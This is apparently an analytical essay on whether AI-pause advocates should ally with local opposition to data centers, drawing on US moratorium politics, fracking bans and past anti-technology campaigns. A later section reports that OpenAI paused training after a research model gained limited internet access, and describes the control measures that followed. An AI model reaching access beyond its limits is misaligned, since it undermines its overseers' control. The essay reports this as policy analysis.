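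Events so far suggest that local fights can move national politicians. By December 2025, towns or counties in at least fourteen states had adopted moratoria (Ruddock, 2025, *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*). Early that month more than 200 groups called for a national one, including faith groups in Florida and physicians in Texas. Sanders endorsed it within about two weeks and introduced the bill in March. He had warned about AI and jobs before, so the local fights may not have changed his views, but they gave him a demand that people in many towns already understood.

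In *Data Center Activism as a Strategic Lever for AI Backlash*, David Karpf, who studies political communication, is unusually open about using data centers to reach a different target. He says that energy use would not be among his top ten worries about AI, and calls local fights "an imperfect vessel" for the wider backlash. He compares them to a bank shot in billiards, which reaches its target by bouncing off the side of the table. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* similarly treats a moratorium as leverage for winning democratic control of AI, and presents the mix of conservative farmers, suburban homeowners and teenagers at hearings as the start of a broad coalition.

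The best reason for supporters of an AI pause to work with the movement against data centers, even as an imperfect ally, is its size. People who fear an AI catastrophe are too few and too scattered to win many elections by themselves, while opponents of data centers won nearly every local vote in November. These opponents also have groups with members, meeting places and experience with officials. If an AI accident frightened the public, the existing movement could respond much faster than a new one.

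### The case against the alliance

People who fear an AI catastrophe also have reasons to avoid the alliance. One is that construction is the wrong thing to halt, because labs could keep training models in existing data centers and spend more on research that makes better use of their chips. If construction then resumed all at once, labs would combine the new methods with a sudden increase in compute, and AI might advance faster than safety researchers could handle.

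This objection is weaker against the Sanders bill than against an ordinary construction pause, because the bill would also stop work on unfinished sites and probably stop new chips. But the bill would help with safety only if researchers and governments used the time well, and it does not fund safety research.

Another objection is that a national moratorium could turn a broad concern into a partisan one. If voters came to see AI safety as the cause of Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, two of the best-known figures on the American left, Republicans might reject later proposals such as limits on the largest training runs. The AI safety movement would also be associated with its allies' weakest arguments. If companies could rebut an exaggerated claim about water use, they might persuade officials to dismiss warnings about AI as well.

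Fracking supports this worry somewhat, since New York's local bans had no Democratic lean until national groups and media took up the issue. Opposition to data centers was still bipartisan in June 2026, but *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026) reports that experts were already asking how long that would last. In November, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium, which suggests that the issue has not yet split along party lines. But he has not joined the Sanders bill, and he wants the halt for different reasons.

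A third difficulty is that an American halt would not bind China. Chinese labs are some months behind, and a long halt could give them the lead, although they would also have fewer new American models to learn from. Many people who want a pause therefore favor a treaty, with inspectors checking what the largest data centers are used for. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would favor trying to slow down on similar terms, according to Sanders's office. Local campaigns in Ohio can't negotiate a treaty with China, but they could make an American government more willing to try.

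Some critics on the left reject moratoria for other reasons. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut and argues that a moratorium would probably concentrate wealth further. This could happen because a halt on building would make existing data centers more valuable, and the largest companies own or rent most of the best ones. Smaller firms, universities and public agencies would have to compete for what was left. The essay proposes democratic oversight of AI development instead. Supporters of a moratorium reply that companies have little reason to accept oversight while they can keep building without it.

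### What each group wants in return

Politicians who call for a moratorium agree on the halt but not on what should end it.

| Proposal | What it would halt | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | AI data centers nationwide, including unfinished ones | Federal approval of AI products, protections for workers, and local, environmental and labor conditions |
| AI Now Institute | New data centers nationwide | A fixed date, after states and localities have had time to write rules |
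| Josh Hawley | Data centers nationwide | A federal guarantee that taxpayers will face no rate increases |
| Raphael Warnock, Georgia senator | Data centers in Georgia | For each project, no higher bills, no pollution and no secret deals |

Only the Sanders bill includes a condition about AI. Hawley's spokesperson described his condition in a Washington Examiner story reposted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page, and Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports Warnock's. Hawley also worries about AI itself, and has questioned experts in the Senate about AI agents that escape control. But Congress could meet his stated condition without limiting any AI model.

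Congress has already come close to passing a law on electricity costs. On September 16, 2026, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*). Supporters said the bill would make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, but it would only make state regulators consider such a rule, according to *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (News From The States, 2026). *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) cites analysts who thought the bill would mostly reinforce a change already under way, as more states set special rates for very large users.

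Trump said he would sign the bill, but Senate Democrats stopped it. One blocked it the day after the House vote, saying it did not go far enough, and proposed an alternative, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill*. By the end of the month Democrats had blocked it again, calling it little more than political messaging, National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026) reported. Another bill, from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require data centers to have their own source of power. Some companies have promised to cover their costs, but Brookings notes that nobody can enforce those promises.

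The Democrats' refusal shows that opponents of data centers did not accept the first offer. But the argument was mostly about how well to protect people who pay electricity bills, so both parties could still support a stronger version. Such a law would barely slow AI. A gas plant large enough to run a gigawatt of AI servers would cost very roughly $3 billion, about 7 percent of the price of the servers. Few labs would cancel a project over that, and some would build sooner because they would not have to wait for the grid.

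Even with a ratepayer law, people who object to secrecy, noise, water use or the loss of farmland would still have reasons to fight. But officials can address those complaints too, with public hearings, quieter equipment, recycled water or a site farther away, and none of these would slow AI either.

The people most likely to stay in the movement are those who distrust AI companies in general. Brookings finds that some residents worry about AI taking jobs and about the power of large technology companies, and see data centers as the visible part of both. Cheaper electricity would not resolve those concerns. The movement could survive a deal on electricity bills if these residents are a large share of the people at hearings. Otherwise, pause advocates could lose their local allies.

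Politicians' support may also be shallow. Texas Governor Greg Abbott's data center pause ended soon after he lost the November election, and Gina Hinojosa's campaign had predicted that he would lift it after the vote (Hawking, 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*).

### What fracking opponents did when offered better rules

The movement against fracking also combined people with different aims. Neighbors worried about wells and water, while climate campaigners wanted to keep gas in the ground. Officials in several states offered strict regulation instead of a ban, and the coalition sometimes split.

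Local resistance helped win a statewide fracking ban in New York. The state's 2011 draft rules would have kept wells out of the watersheds that supply New York City and Syracuse, where much of the public concern had started. But opponents had little reason to compromise while delay worked in their favor, and they kept pressing until the state adopted the ban three years later.

Illinois's coalition split over a 2013 fracking law. Statewide environmental groups, including the Sierra Club's Illinois chapter, helped negotiate the law, which supporters described as the strictest in the country. Residents of southern Illinois, where companies hoped to drill, wanted a moratorium and felt that the larger groups had bargained it away. The law discouraged drilling almost as well as a ban would have, at least while prices were low. The state issued one permit for high-volume fracking, in 2017, and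 the company gave it up within months.

A similar bargain in Colorado turned out worse for campaigners. In August 2014 Jared Polis, then a congressman, withdrew two ballot measures that would have restricted drilling. In exchange, Governor John Hickenlooper set up a task force and asked the state to drop its lawsuit over Longmont's drilling rules. The task force recommended only modest changes, and many activists felt that Polis had given up their best chance. Four years later they put Proposition 112 on the ballot and lost.

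In both of those states, established organizations and politicians accepted the deal, but many residents near the drilling did not. If Congress offered a good ratepayer law, elected Democrats and consumer groups would probably accept it. Some local groups would keep fighting, but for their own towns. While a fracking ban gave both neighbors and climate campaigners at least part of what they wanted, a data center ban gives neighbors what they want but helps pause advocates only if the developer can't build elsewhere.

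New York also offers some evidence that a local movement can go on to win larger goals. After the fracking ban, many of the same groups fought gas pipelines, and in 2016 the state refused a permit for one of the largest. They then joined the campaign for a 2019 law that requires deep cuts in the state's greenhouse gas emissions. The fracking campaign was only one influence on that law, which passed soon after Democrats took full control of the legislature. In 2025 the state also reversed one of the movement's gains by approving a gas pipeline it had earlier refused. Still, the activists who began by opposing wells near their homes kept working on the wider problem of fossil fuels for years after the ban removed that threat.

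### Earlier campaigns against technologies

Campaigners have helped stop or slow other technologies that powerful governments and companies wanted. The closest match for a local campaign with a global aim is in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons near Semipalatinsk. In 1989 the poet Olzhas Suleimenov started a protest movement there, drawing on anger about radiation. The authorities canceled 11 of that year's 18 planned tests, and the site closed in 1991. Kazakhstan also gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons it had inherited, but American diplomacy and money probably mattered more to that decision than the protests did.

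An earlier campaign against testing had a less encouraging result. In the 1950s and early 1960s, many Americans learned that fallout from nuclear tests was getting into milk and children's teeth. Their alarm helped produce the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, but the United States moved its testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Once the treaty had dealt with the fallout, most of the public lost interest, and the arms race went on. A ratepayer law could similarly end most of the public's interest in data centers while AI development continues.

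Genetically modified crops are the best example of restrictions spreading from lower to higher levels of government. British opposition to them rose from 33 to 51 percent between 1996 and 1999, although the crops had caused no disaster. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients, and several national governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. In 1999 a group of governments refused to approve any more, and new approvals stopped for several years. In 2018 Europe grew about 100,000 hectares of these crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. The campaign had allies in government, such as Green parties, and it objected to the technology itself. National governments could also block decisions for the whole union, a power that American counties lack.

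In Germany, decades of protest against nuclear power had built a strong Green Party before the Fukushima accident in 2011. Chancellor Angela Merkel had extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010, but after the accident she decided to close them. The last ones shut in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy expensive. The accident changed the policy quickly because a political party and a large movement were already in place and could use it to push for closure.

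Some projects have been cancelled under much less pressure. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight in northern Sweden to prepare for an experiment on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected in an open letter, and the flight never took place. But a university project with no customers is much easier to stop than an industry worth trillions of dollars.

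These are brief sketches of complicated events, and nobody has measured precisely how much protest contributed to any of them. They are also mostly successes, and a fair test would include failed campaigns, which historians are less likely to write about. The examples do show that commercial and military interests don't always win. But in most of the successes, campaigners openly objected to the technology they wanted to stop, while most local campaigns against data centers avoid arguing about AI.

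### Pauses that AI companies chose themselves

OpenAI, rather than any local government, made the only known pauses in frontier training in 2026. In August, it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

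These pauses stopped training directly and immediately, which no zoning ban can do. They were also short, covered one company, and ended when that company decided they should. OpenAI paused because of how its own models behaved, and local opposition played no known part.

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, would be easy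 to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions much.

The main weakness of a limit on construction is that researchers may find ways to do more with less compute. A limit on AI's abilities would still apply if they did. But it would let companies build as many data centers as they liked, so it would not help people who live near them. The proposal came less than a month after an election in which data centers were a major issue, while Democrats were preparing new AI bills. Fear of those bills may have encouraged the proposal, but there is no direct evidence of this.

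Public pressure could matter more if the companies can't agree on a pause. Each lab would have a reason to cheat on a voluntary limit, and a law could remove that reason for American companies. Legislators who have spent two years hearing about data centers may be more willing to pass such a law, if someone explains how it differs from a law about electricity bills.

Local bans could also make such a law harder to enforce. Inspectors checking for forbidden training runs would want the most powerful chips to be in a few large sites, which are easy to find from satellite images. If refusals push developers toward more, smaller sites, or toward other countries, inspectors will have more places to check.
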